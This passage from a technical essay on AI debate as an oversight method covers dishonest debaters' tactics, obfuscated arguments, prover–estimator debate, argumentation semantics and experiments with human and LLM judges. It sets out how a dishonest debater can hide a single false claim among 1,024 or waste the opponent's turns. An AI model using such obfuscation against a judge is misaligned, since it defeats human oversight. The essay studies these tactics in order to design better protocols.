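A debater can also use up the other side's turns. In another example from Kovařík and Carey, one feature reveals an unlikely problem, and a second reveals an equally unlikely fix. The judge's estimate drops to zero only when the dishonest debater mentions the problem, and the honest debater then has to use a turn to point out the fix. In a harsher version, each problem takes several turns to explain away. A limit that is long enough for the question alone may therefore be too short for the question plus the distractions.

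When the model's features are independent pieces of evidence for or against one claim, the order of speaking makes no difference and the judge can sometimes stop early. Suppose the debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge's odds are 20 to 1 against the proponent, and the proponent's latest point doubled the odds in favour. If the proponent has three points left, they can multiply those odds by at most eight, which isn't enough to reach even odds. The judge can then end the debate without changing the winner, provided the two answers under dispute are "certainly true" and "certainly false". This stopping rule resembles stability, but it applies to evidence whose effects accumulate.

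### Objections that nobody raised

If a line of argument ends before the depth limit, the adjudicator may want to treat the silence as evidence, as Barnes and colleagues instruct their judge to do. They don't apply this instruction at the limit, where a debater can no longer choose whether to concede or challenge an objection. Except at that limit, their rules treat an argument as correct if the other debater can't show a flaw in it.

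That assumption fails for obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the flaw even if both know the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* illustrates the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number known to be composite but too hard to factor. The honest debater offers a test showing that it has factors and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number.

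Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the test. They worry more about arguments that look ordinary, and they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied. To construct one, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the conclusion is true and about 50% likely to be true if the conclusion is false, then argues both for the subclaim and for the step from it to the conclusion. The debater repeats this for each new claim.

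Their version in formal logic makes the effect exact. To defend a false claim $F$, choose a statement $A$ that is true with probability one half, and assert both $A$ and $A\Rightarrow F$. Then choose $B$ and $C$ in the same way and split each assertion again:

$$\begin{aligned}
A:&\quad B\Rightarrow A, &&(B\Rightarrow A)\Rightarrow A;\\
A\Rightarrow F:&\quad C\Rightarrow(A\Rightarrow F), &&(C\Rightarrow(A\Rightarrow F))\Rightarrow(A\Rightarrow F).
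\end{aligned}$$

Exactly one of the four final claims is false, and each is equally likely to be false. For example, if $A$ is false, the first claim is false when $B$ is true, and the second is false when $B$ is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. An opponent who has to follow a single line and chooses at random finds the false claim in about one debate in a thousand. In the rest, the opponent reaches a true claim, has no valid attack on it, and loses.

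A different semantics wouldn't help, as with any objection missing from the record. The opponent could say, "At least one of these 1,024 claims is false, but I don't know which." An adjudicator who accepted this could record it as a dependency requiring at least one of the 1,024 possible attacks to succeed. The conclusion needs every claim, so it would be out in every completion. But an opponent facing a sound proof can say the same thing, and Barnes and Christiano found no general way for the judge to tell the two situations apart. The honest debater may know only from experience with many similar problems that a flaw in the honest argument would be easy to find, and that experience is hard to convey in a debate.

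Checking more claims helps only if the argument is small or would remain sound despite a few errors. Honest arguments are often large, and a few errors can make them unsound. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments about physics as trees, and less than half of each tree contained about 30 claims. If a conclusion needed 30 independent claims and the judge were 99% sure of each, the judge should be only $0.99^{30}\approx74\%$ sure of the conclusion.

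### Prover–estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate as a way round obfuscated arguments. It doesn't require anyone to locate the flaw. According to Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, a round works as follows:

1. The prover divides a claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover chooses the subclaim whose probability seems most wrong.
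4. That subclaim becomes the next claim, and the process repeats until it reaches one simple enough for a trusted check.

The prover earns reward by showing that the estimator's probabilities are wrong. In the example with four final claims, an estimator who can't find the false one can assign each a 75% probability of being true. Whichever claim the prover chooses will be true three times out of four, as the estimator said, so the prover can't earn reward by hiding the flaw.

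As Guan and Hou summarise the theory, an honest prover has a positive expected reward, and a dishonest prover who faces well-calibrated probabilities has a negative one. This result depends on three assumptions. The claim must have a proof that reaches checkable statements after a manageable number of divisions. The estimator must respond as well as possible to the prover's way of dividing claims. Small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not greatly change the status of the claim they support.

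The last assumption excludes many long arguments. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,024 independent subclaims. If the estimator gives each a probability of 0.9999, the conclusion has a probability of about 0.90, but at 0.999 it drops to 0.36. An estimator can hardly be accurate enough to distinguish 0.9999 from 0.999, so an honest prover would need an argument with some redundancy, such as several independent checks of the same result.

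Guan and Hou tested the protocol on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. Larger commercial models checked the final claims by majority vote. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator trained after every batch of debates to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). The prover trained by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration.

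Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 without a clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. The prover's behaviour barely changed from that of the original model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to one half at every level.

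Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can learn. The limitations they list allow a simpler explanation, since the models were small, the debates were shallow and the feedback was noisy. The experiment shows that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that a small model will learn from them. It doesn't test whether the protocol defeats hidden flaws, because Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation. They also say that the results don't refute the protocol.

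### How much the judge has to read

Even if the debaters finish, the judge may not have time to read everything. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of the input and the transcript a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. Their main method handles a computation made of $s$ simple logical operations, called gates:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
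2. Bob either accepts the result or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob named, and then Alice's values for its output and its two inputs.

Naming the gate takes about $\log_2 s$ bits, so the judge reads at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination, although nobody questions an earlier copy of a debater, as in the protocol of Barnes and colleagues. In terms of attacks, Alice makes $s$ claims that must all hold, Bob attacks one, and the judge checks that attack. The judge doesn't need to check the other claims, because if any claim were false, Bob would have attacked a false one.

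The judge can't manage with many fewer readings. With $\ell$ yes-or-no readings, there are at most $2^\ell$ places the judge could look at across all possible sequences of answers. So if the verdict can depend on any of the $n$ bits of the input, $\ell$ must be at least $\log_2 n$. Letting the judge choose places at random and err up to a third of the time saves at most three readings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that debates in which the judge reads a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ can decide everything in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra advice for each input length.

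The paper says that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs only around 20 readings however complex the problem is. But that number is the minimum for a verdict that depends on the whole input, and a computation with a trillion gates could take up to 43 readings by the paper's method. That is still very few, though Alice would have to write down a trillion values.

The result also depends on Bob finding the false claim. If he can run the same computation as Alice, he only has to compare his values with hers. For the hardest problems covered by the theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, for whom no argument is obfuscated. They leave open whether so few readings would be enough with realistic debaters, or with a judge whose workings the debaters can't inspect, such as a large language model.

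## Choosing a semantics by its formal properties

An adjudicator with a complete record still has to choose a semantics. Test cases such as the three reviewers show that semantics disagree, but each covers only one graph. In *On principle-based evaluation of extension-based argumentation semantics*, Baroni and Giacomin (2007) argued that comparing semantics by examples had become inadequate as the number of semantics grew, and proposed general criteria instead. Debates give another reason to want such criteria, because a debater may find and exploit a flaw in the rule using a graph that nobody tested.

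### From examples to principles

Voting theory faced the same problem. There are many voting rules, and Kenneth Arrow compared them by stating requirements and asking which rules could meet them. Van der Torre and Vesic (2017), in *The Principle-Based Approach to Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, apply this method to argumentation in three steps:

1. Treat a semantics as a function $\sigma$ that takes an attack graph and returns a set of extensions.
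2. State each principle as a constraint on such functions, which a semantics either satisfies or violates.
3. Prove which semantics satisfy which principles, and study how the principles relate to one another.

"The Principle-Based Approach to Abstract Argumentation Semantics" classifies 15 semantics by 27 principles. One principle, language independence, requires that renaming the arguments never changes the outcome, and all 15 satisfy it. One counterexample is enough to show that a semantics violates a principle, but the counterexample may be a graph that a particular debate protocol can't produce.

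### Existence, uniqueness and defence

*Existence* requires every graph to have at least one extension, and stable semantics violates it. *Uniqueness* requires every graph to have exactly one, and grounded and ideal semantics satisfy it. In the altered proof debate, where $d$ and $e$ attack each other, both of these semantics give $\{b\}$. They differ if the charge of circularity, $e$, also attacks itself. The grounded labelling still leaves the root claim $r$ undecided. But $\{r,b,d\}$ is now the only preferred extension and therefore the ideal one, so ideal semantics accepts $r$.

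The principle of *admissibility* requires every extension to be an admissible set. *Reinstatement* requires every extension to contain all the arguments it defends. Naive semantics violates both in the original debate. Its extension $\{r,b,d\}$ contains $d$ but no answer to $e$, and its extension $\{r,b,e\}$ omits the objection $c$, although $e$ defeats $c$'s only attacker. Without reinstatement, a debater could answer every objection to a claim and still not get it accepted.

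*Strong admissibility* rules out circular defence. A set $S$ strongly defends $x$ if, for every attacker of $x$, some other member of $S$ attacks it and $S\setminus\{x\}$ strongly defends that member. In the altered debate, $\{r,b,d\}$ is admissible but not strongly admissible, because $d$ is the only member that attacks $d$'s attacker. If the proponent adds $f$, "The proof of step 4 never uses step 5", the set $\{r,b,d,f\}$ is strongly admissible.

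Grounded semantics is the only semantics on finite graphs that satisfies existence, strong admissibility and reinstatement together. Reinstatement requires every extension to contain the unattacked arguments, then everything they defend, and so on, so every extension contains the whole grounded extension. Strong admissibility requires every defence to lead back to unattacked arguments in finitely many steps, so an extension can contain nothing else.

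### Additions that should not matter

If someone adds "This sentence is false" to the original debate as an argument that attacks only itself, grounded and preferred semantics still reject $r$, but stable semantics gives no verdict. A losing debater could use this trick to prevent a verdict in any debate judged by stable semantics.

Caminada, Carnielli and Dunne introduced two principles against such effects. One of them, *crash resistance*, requires that no graph be *contaminating*. A graph $G^*$ is contaminating if $\sigma(G^*\cup G)=\sigma(G^*)$ for every graph $G$ that shares no arguments with it. Stable semantics violates crash resistance because a single self-attacking argument is contaminating.

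*Non-interference* is stricter. Let $G{\downarrow}_U$ be the part of the graph $G$ that consists of the arguments in $U$ and the attacks between them. The principle requires

$$\sigma(G{\downarrow}_U)=\{E\cap U : E\in\sigma(G)\}$$

whenever no attack connects $U$ to the rest of the graph in either direction. An adjudicator could then put the records of two unrelated debates into one graph without changing the outcome of either.

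*Directionality* requires the same equation to hold whenever no argument outside $U$ attacks $U$, even if arguments in $U$ attack arguments outside it. An argument's status can then depend only on arguments from which a chain of attacks leads to it. Directionality implies non-interference, which implies crash resistance.

Semi-stable semantics satisfies non-interference but not directionality. This is why the opponent could win the altered debate by making $e$ attack a meaningless, self-attacking sentence. The proponent can win the same debate by adding such a sentence, $w_1$, and making $r$ attack it. The labelling with $r$ in is then the only one that leaves nothing undecided, so semi-stable semantics keeps only that labelling, even though $w_1$ attacks only itself.

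The opponent can reply with another self-attacking sentence, $w_2$, which $c$ attacks. Each labelling now leaves one meaningless sentence undecided, so both are semi-stable again. Under stable semantics, adding $w_1$ also makes the proponent win, but adding $w_2$ as well leaves no stable labelling.

Van der Torre and Vesic list two weaker principles that separate these effects. Under *weak directionality*, outside additions cannot create a new outcome for $U$, and under *semi-directionality*, they cannot remove one. Stable semantics satisfies only weak directionality. Semi-stable semantics satisfies neither, since $w_1$ removes the opponent's outcome and $w_2$ restores it.

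Under a directional semantics, the adjudicator can delete every argument that has no path of attacks to $r$ before computing any labels. No deleted argument attacks a remaining one, so $r$ keeps its status. Debaters therefore gain nothing by filling the record with statements irrelevant to the root claim.

Directionality doesn't protect $r$ from nonsense that attacks it, directly or indirectly. The sentence "No statement in this transcript can be trusted" still leaves everything undecided under grounded and preferred semantics, even though both are directional. A single disputed attack can also affect the outcome. *A Principle-based Robustness Analysis of Admissibility-based Argumentation Semantics* (Rienstra, Sakama and colleagues, 2020) classifies seven semantics by how they behave when someone adds or removes one attack.

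An adjudicator who is unsure which way an attack runs may draw it in both directions. *Skepticism adequacy* requires that making attacks mutual in this way never add a skeptically accepted argument. Preferred semantics violates this principle. In the earlier example, three reviewers each attack the root claim, while $x$ attacks $y$, $y$ attacks $z$ and $z$ attacks $x$, so everything is undecided. If the adjudicator is unsure about the dispute between $x$ and $y$ and adds an attack from $y$ to $x$, the only preferred extension is $\{y\}$ and the root claim is out, so the verdict is firmer even though the adjudicator added the attack out of doubt. Ideal and semi-stable semantics also violate the principle, while grounded and CF2 semantics satisfy it.

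### Results for the main semantics

The first eight rows below combine results from Baroni and colleagues with those of van der Torre and Vesic. The last two rows follow *A Principle-Based Analysis of Weakly Admissible Semantics* by Dauphin, Rienstra and van der Torre.

| Semantics | Number of extensions | Admissible | Strongly admissible | Reinstatement | Directional | Non-interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
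| Grounded | exactly one | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ideal | exactly one | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Preferred | at least one | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Semi-stable | at least one | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Stable | possibly none | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Stage | at least one | no | no | no | no | yes |
| CF2 | at least one | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Stage2 | at least one | no | no | no | yes | yes |
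| Weakly preferred | at least one | no | no | yes | left open | — |
| Weakly grounded | sometimes several | no | no | yes | no | — |

In the first eight rows, crash resistance has the same entries as non-interference. Dauphin and colleagues did not examine non-interference.

Dauphin and colleagues' counterexample to directionality for weakly grounded semantics has two arguments, $p$ and $q$, that attack each other. On their own, $p$ and $q$ have only the empty weakly grounded extension. If $q$ also attacks one member of a ring of three arguments, there are two extensions, one containing $p$ and the other containing $q$, even though nothing in the ring attacks either of them. Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht (2020) state in *Comparing Weak Admissibility Semantics to their Dung-style Counterparts* that weakly preferred semantics is directional, but Dauphin and colleagues point out that the paper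 gives no proof.

Published tables can contain mistakes, so the entries that matter are worth testing on a small graph. Van der Torre and Vesic's table marks eager semantics as directional, but a counterexample in the same article shows that it isn't. Eager semantics accepts the largest admissible set contained in every semi-stable extension. In the altered debate this set is $\{b\}$, but it becomes $\{r,b,d\}$ after the proponent adds $w_1$, which confirms that the table entry is wrong.

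### When debaters attack only each other

The table covers all finite graphs, but a protocol can rule many of them out. If each claim belongs to one of the two debaters and they attack only each other's claims, the graph has no odd cycles and therefore has a stable labelling. Every preferred labelling is also stable. Suppose a preferred labelling left some arguments undecided. Those arguments and the attacks between them would also form a graph without odd cycles, so they would have a stable labelling. Adding its accepted arguments to the preferred extension would give a larger admissible set, which is impossible.

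On these records, preferred, stable, semi-stable and stage semantics therefore agree, and all four are directional. A rule against attacks on one's own side makes several of the differences in the table irrelevant, but self-contradictory statements still need care. Suppose a debater says "No statement in this transcript can be trusted," which attacks itself. If the adjudicator drops only that self-attack, nothing attacks the statement and it defeats every claim of the other side. The adjudicator should instead strike the statement from the record or give the other debater a turn to point out the contradiction.

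Ordinary semantics ignores who made a claim. Yu, Li and van der Torre (2026), in *Agent defense in abstract argumentation*, add a set of agents to the graph and record which agents hold which arguments. They then define two kinds of defence for a set $E$ and an argument $x$:

- *Individual defence*: one agent who holds $x$ also holds arguments in $E$ that answer every attack on $x$.
- *Collective defence*: for every attack on $x$, some agent who holds $x$ also holds an argument in $E$ that answers it. Different agents may answer different attacks.

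When two debaters attack only each other's claims, both definitions reduce to ordinary defence, because any attack on a claim's attacker comes from the debater who made the claim. In the original proof debate, the complete extension is $\{b,c,e\}$ under all three definitions.

The definitions give different results when a debater contradicts itself. Suppose the opponent objects in $c$ that step 5 may divide by zero, but later says in $h$, "The divisor in step 5 is at least 1." Then $h$ attacks $c$. Under the four classical semantics, $c$ is out and $r$ is in. Under either kind of agent defence, the proponent can't use the opponent's statement to defend $r$, so the only complete extension is $\{b,e,h\}$. This extension neither contains nor attacks $r$, so the adjudicator needs a burden of persuasion to name a winner.

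This is a poor result for a judge who wants to know whether the proof is correct, because the opponent's admission is evidence no matter who made it. The framework allows several agents to hold the same argument, so $r$ is accepted if the proponent adopts $h$. Agent defence is therefore better suited to a contest that rewards each debater only for its own work than to a debate meant to find the right answer.

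It is more useful for teams. Suppose two copies of a model defend $r$. One answers the objection about the lemma with $b$, and the other answers the objection about division with $d$ and $f$. $r$ is accepted under collective defence but not under individual defence, because neither copy can answer both objections. If the adjudicator treats the copies as one agent, $r$ is accepted under individual defence too. Yu and colleagues turn this into the principle that merging two agents who don't attack each other must never change the extensions. Both kinds of agent defence violate this principle.

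Another principle, particularly relevant to AI systems that can be copied, requires that removing one of two agents with exactly the same arguments never change the outcome. Agent defence satisfies this principle, but "social" semantics violate it because they prefer arguments held by more agents. Under social semantics, a debater could therefore strengthen a claim by having more copies repeat it.

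### Matching the semantics to the task

If every debate must end with a reward, the adjudicator needs a rule for undecided root claims and a semantics that gives every graph at least one labelling. Grounded and ideal semantics are the simplest choices because they give each graph exactly one labelling, so the root claim has only one label to interpret. Any such semantics that respects Caminada's two labelling conditions needs the rule for undecided claims, because the three reviewers' graph has only one complete labelling, and $r$ is undecided in it.

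To keep irrelevant additions to the debate from changing the verdict, the adjudicator should choose a directional semantics, such as grounded, ideal, preferred, CF2 or stage2. CF2 and stage2 have a serious drawback if someone will rely on the claim, because they may accept it even when some attacks on it are unanswered.

Grounded semantics is the best fit for certifying answers because it is the only one in the table that never accepts a claim based on circular defence. However, it leaves more claims undecided, including correct proofs caught in a standoff and proofs that every preferred labelling rejects.

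The adjudicator can combine grounded and preferred semantics. A proof passes if the grounded labelling accepts it, fails if every preferred labelling rejects it, and otherwise goes to a person or another round of debate. No proof can both pass and fail, because every preferred labelling accepts all the arguments that the grounded labelling accepts.

### Principles that conflict

One objection to the method is that no semantics can satisfy every attractive principle. *I-maximality* forbids any extension from being a proper subset of another. *Allowing abstention* requires that if one extension contains an argument and another attacks it, some third extension must do neither. Suppose two arguments $p$ and $q$ attack each other, and a conflict-free semantics allows both $\{p\}$ and $\{q\}$. Abstention then requires an extension that neither contains nor attacks $p$. This extension can't contain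 $q$, which attacks $p$, so it must be empty. But the empty set is a proper subset of $\{p\}$, which violates I-maximality. Admissibility also conflicts with treating odd and even cycles alike, as Baroni and colleagues explain.

The principles also rest on intuition. Yu and colleagues cite Horty among those who reject reinstatement as a general rule, even though it may look obvious. Dauphin and colleagues write that axioms should ideally have some philosophical motivation, but that researchers have so far used principles mainly to tell semantics apart and to help with computation.

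Defenders of the method reply that a principle can be useful without being desirable. Yu and colleagues treat principles as either requirements or neutral properties that make the consequences of choosing a semantics explicit. A proof that two principles conflict is also useful, because the adjudicator can then stop looking for a semantics that satisfies both.

In debates, some principles can also be justified with less reliance on intuition. Without directionality, the proponent can win the altered debate by adding $w_1$, even though it is no evidence about the proof. Violating I-maximality gives neither debater a comparable way to win. Complete semantics violates it in the altered debate, because its extension $\{b\}$ lies inside both $\{r,b,d\}$ and $\{b,c,e\}$, but skeptical acceptance still matches grounded semantics and credulous acceptance still matches preferred semantics.

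## How human and language-model judges compare with the semantics

An adjudicator can choose a semantics for its formal properties, but a person or a language model often reads the transcript and names a winner directly. Their verdict may differ from the computed one. In the original proof debate, every classical semantics labels the root claim $r$ out. A judge who accepts the proof anyway may have made one of three errors:

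- *Misreading the attacks*: the judge didn't notice that $e$, the charge of circularity, attacks $d$.
- *Mislabelling the graph*: the judge saw all five attacks, noticed that both objections have a reply, and stopped there.
- *Overriding the label*: the judge worked out that $r$ is out but accepted the proof because the theorem is in a textbook.

The verdict is the same in each case, so recording only verdicts can't distinguish the errors. To detect misreading, the experimenter has to ask the judge which arguments attack which. To detect mislabelling, the experimenter can give the judge the correct graph without any text. To detect overriding, the experimenter can keep the graph fixed and change the subject so that the judge's prior beliefs favour a different answer.

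### Whether a defended claim recovers fully

The earliest experiments used a claim with one objection and one reply, like the line $r,a,b$ about the lemma. In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) reported two studies of this pattern and of a variant with two conflicting replies. Participants rated a conclusion on a seven-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". Their confidence fell when an objection appeared and rose again when a reply defeated it, but not to its original level. Two conflicting replies also raised confidence again.

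Labels can't represent a partial recovery, because $r$ is simply in both before the objection and after the reply. A graded semantics can. QuAD, the semantics used in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, gives each argument $x$ a starting strength $\tau(x)$, which attackers reduce. If a graph contains only attacks, the final strength is

$$\sigma(x)=\tau(x)\prod_{y\text{ attacks }x}(1-\sigma(y)).$$

If every argument starts with strength 0.5, $r$ has strength 0.5 alone, 0.25 after the objection $a$, and 0.375 after the reply $b$. The formula therefore gives the same pattern of a fall and a partial recovery.

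But the pattern doesn't show that people reason this way. Someone who is only 90% sure that $b$ answers $a$ should also end up less confident than before the objection. Participants may also have inferred a different graph from the one intended. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, point out that each attack in the 2010 experiments contradicted a premise of its target, and nothing showed which side was more reliable. Theories of structured argumentation treat such conflicts as attacks in both directions. If $r$ and $a$ attack each other, and so do $a$ and $b$, the grounded labelling leaves all three undecided, and only one of the two preferred labellings accepts $r$. A participant who saw the conflicts this way had good reason to remain doubtful about $r$. Rahwan and colleagues didn't test whether participants saw the intended attacks, so their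 data can't rule this out.

Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014) compared people's evaluations of arguments with a logic by Prakken and Sartor in which some arguments have priority over others. That comparison also depends on whether people agree about which attacks succeed, which has to be settled before any argument is labelled.

### Drawing the attacks before judging them

Guillaume and colleagues tested misreading directly. They recruited 130 students at the University of Luxembourg and divided them into groups of three to five. Each group received one set of arguments, written to match one of three graphs:

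| Graph | Participants |
|---|---|
| a claim, an objection and one reply | 45 |
| a claim, an objection and two replies that attack each other | 60 |
| a claim, an objection and three replies that attack one another in a ring | 25 |

In one set, the claim is that a specimen consists of an enzyme, because its only ingredient is amylase, which a 1972 encyclopedia lists as an enzyme. The objection cites a 2006 article that says amylase is not an enzyme. Two studies from 2011 correct the article, but one calls amylase a biologically active enzyme and the other an inactive one.

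The students first drew the attacks alone, then discussed them with their group, then drew them alone again. They followed the same three steps to mark each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. Their instructions were to ignore their own knowledge and to accept an argument unless another argument gave them reason to reject it.

After discussion, the students correctly drew or omitted 89% of the arrows in the first graph, 83% in the second and 88% in the third. Discussion mainly helped them find attacks they had missed, raising the share of intended attacks they drew from 64% to 80%.

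In their final answers, the students most often accepted the claim and rejected the objection in all three graphs, and left conflicting replies undecided. Every semantics gives this result for the first graph. For the second, preferred and CF2 semantics give it, while the grounded labelling leaves everything undecided. Of the three semantics that Guillaume and colleagues compared, only CF2 gives it for the third. The table shows how many of the 500 final judgements each semantics predicted correctly. Guessing would predict a third of them.

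| Semantics | Applied to the intended graph | Applied to the graph each student drew |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 49.2% | 55.4% |
| Preferred | 68.0% | 63.4% |
| CF2 | 72.4% | 63.6% |

The evidence that grounded semantics does not describe these students' judgements is fairly strong. On the intended graphs, grounded and preferred semantics differ only about the claim and the objection in the second graph, which account for 120 judgements. Agreement with preferred semantics was 18.8 percentage points higher, a difference of 94 judgements, so at least 94 of the 120 agreed with preferred semantics.

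The evidence for CF2 over preferred semantics is weaker. It comes from 25 students who judged the claim and the objection in the third graph. Of their 50 judgements, 28 agreed with CF2, 6 with preferred semantics and 16 with neither. The students had just talked in five groups, so their answers weren't independent, and they all read the same set of arguments.

Many of these students also drew an extra arrow from the claim to the objection. With that arrow, the claim defends itself, so preferred semantics, like CF2, accepts the claim, rejects the objection and leaves the ring undecided. A student who saw the conflict as mutual could therefore have followed either semantics. When applied to the students' own drawings, the two semantics match their judgments almost equally well.

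Guillaume and colleagues reply that the intended graphs predicted the judgements better than the drawings did, so students probably didn't work from their drawings. One of the figures behind this comparison seems to be a misprint. Their table lists CF2 as predicting 56.4% of final judgements when applied to the graph each group had agreed on, the same figure as for the first judgements, but their counts of individual answers imply 66.4%. With that figure, the intended graphs still predicted better, but by 6 points instead of 16.

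An experimenter can separate misreading from mislabelling by comparing labels with drawings, provided people judge the graph they drew. This design can't detect overriding, because nobody measured the students' prior beliefs about the subject.

### Cautious judges and a ring of six

Cramer and Guillaume had already published part of these judgements in 2018, so that paper isn't separate evidence for CF2. They ran a second study in 2019, with 61 participants and 12 graphs, and again let participants discuss the arguments in groups. In *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, Cramer and van der Torre (2023) report that grounded and CF2 semantics both predicted the answers better than preferred, semi-stable, stage and stage2 semantics. Grounded semantics had been the worst predictor in the earlier data.

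The individual answers help explain the change. Cramer and Guillaume set aside 12 participants who often answered incoherently, which suggests that they mislabelled arguments under any semantics. Twenty-two of the other 49 marked an argument undecided whenever they saw a reason for doubt, much as the grounded labelling does. The remaining 27 were less ready to mark arguments undecided, and most of them agreed with CF2 on 11 of the 12 graphs. An average over all participants therefore mixes at least two ways of judging.

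The exception was a ring of six arguments, where CF2 allows two opposite arguments to be accepted together. Of the bolder participants' judgements, 33% matched CF2, while 60% matched preferred, semi-stable, stage2 and SCF2 semantics. SCF2 avoids CF2's strange outcomes with an extra rule: if an argument and its attackers are not in an odd cycle, an extension that contains none of the attackers must contain the argument.

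Across all the graphs, SCF2 predicted slightly better than CF2 and grounded semantics, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Cramer and van der Torre developed SCF2 partly in response to these studies, so it needs a test on new data.

### Language models that rank arguments

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* tested how GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B ranked arguments by strength without seeing the argument graph. The arguments came from 19 short DebatePedia debates, which averaged 13 arguments each, and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. All the graphs were acyclic. The models' rankings were compared with those produced by QuAD, with every argument's starting strength set to 0.5. On the scale used here, 1 means the two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

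| Instructions | DebatePedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| rank the arguments | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| reason step by step, with three worked examples | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The models scored lower on longer debates. With worked examples, they scored 0.43 on the act with 11 arguments, but 0.28 and 0.33 on the acts with 33 and 39. The order of the arguments also affected the models' scores, although it has no effect on QuAD. When Llama 3 70B received the arguments in random orders that were still consistent with the direction of the links, its score fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model had apparently relied on the flow of the conversation to guess which arguments were related.

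The models often misread how arguments were linked. When they listed the attacks and supports, their best average score was 0.71 on DebatePedia and 0.59 on the play, where 1 means finding every link and inventing none. Instructions that helped the models recover links usually improved their rankings too. But the models never ranked arguments from the correct graph, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error came from mislabelling. DeepSeek R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, did no better than the best of the other four models on the play and worse than all of them on DebatePedia. All five models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

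A judge that matched QuAD perfectly could still pick the wrong winner. If the proponent adds $f$, "The proof of step 4 never uses step 5", to the original proof debate, the root claim $r$ is now in and the objection $c$ is out. But with starting strengths of 0.5, QuAD gives $r$ a strength of 0.26 and $c$ 0.31, so it ranks the rejected objection above the accepted claim.

*GRASP* had newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how strongly arguments attack one another. For most pairs of models, the ratings had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.95. But in one debate, some models found at least a weak attack between nearly all pairs of arguments, while others found one for little more than half of the pairs. The models were compared only with each other, so the results can't reveal a misreading that they share.

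The same experiments also tested whether giving the judges an explicit criterion, "structural sufficiency", would make direct rankings more consistent. An argument meets this criterion if each of its attackers is itself attacked. In multi-turn debates, agreement between the judges instead fell from 0.31 to 0.06. The criterion also differs from acceptance under any classical semantics. In the original proof debate, $r$ meets it, because $b$ attacks $a$ and $d$ attacks $c$, even though $e$ defeats $d$.

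*Argumentation computation with large language models*, a 2024 benchmark by Li, Fang and colleagues, targets mislabelling, since it concerns computing extensions. Some of the same researchers later built LLM-ASPIC+ (2025), which uses a grounded extension to guide the model's final answer. An adjudicator can avoid mislabelling by running the grounded procedure as an ordinary program, but misreading is harder to avoid because someone still has to draw the graph.

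### Giving a model the grounded labels

Han and colleagues tested this division of labour on fact-checking. Their method treats each retrieved passage as an argument. A model identifies which passages contradict each other, and the more credible passage attacks the less credible one. A program computes the grounded extension, and a language model then answers the question using all the passages, their credibility scores and the list of accepted passages.

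One question was whether a spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's esophagus. According to a headline, it had, but according to the article below it, the hole was a tear caused by vomiting. The article's text had a credibility score of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text defeated the headline. The model had answered yes without the scores and labels, but correctly answered no when given them.

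The overall gains were small and depended on the dataset. The table gives accuracy with ten retrieved passages per question.

| Information given to the model | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| passages only | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
| scores and labels for every question | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |
| scores and labels only when some passage is rejected | 78.40% | 80.50% | 84.00% |

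The grounded extension accepted every passage for 73% of the questions in CONFACT, 82% in AVeriTeC and 94% in DeepFact-Bench. In these cases the labels gave the model no reason to prefer one passage to another. Han and colleagues introduced the selective version after noticing this, so its advantage needs confirmation on other data. On CONFACT, the labels helped only when combined with credibility scores. Accuracy was 76.72% with labels but no scores, lower than with passages alone.

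Han and colleagues also tried using grounded labels to predict the outcomes in their six debate datasets. A model that received credibility scores and grounded labels was right in 75.39% of cases, compared with 74.38% for a model that judged the text directly. Their graded formula did better, at 78.41%. These percentages measure agreement with the actual outcome, such as a shift in audience opinion, and that outcome may not depend on whether anyone answered the objections.

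One comparison nearly isolates how a language model uses a graph. A model that received the same arguments, links, strength ratings and initial estimate as the formula was right in 75.07% of cases, less often than the formula. Because both had the same graph, new misreadings of the links can't easily explain the gap. The model may have combined the numbers badly or given its own opinion more weight than the graph, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

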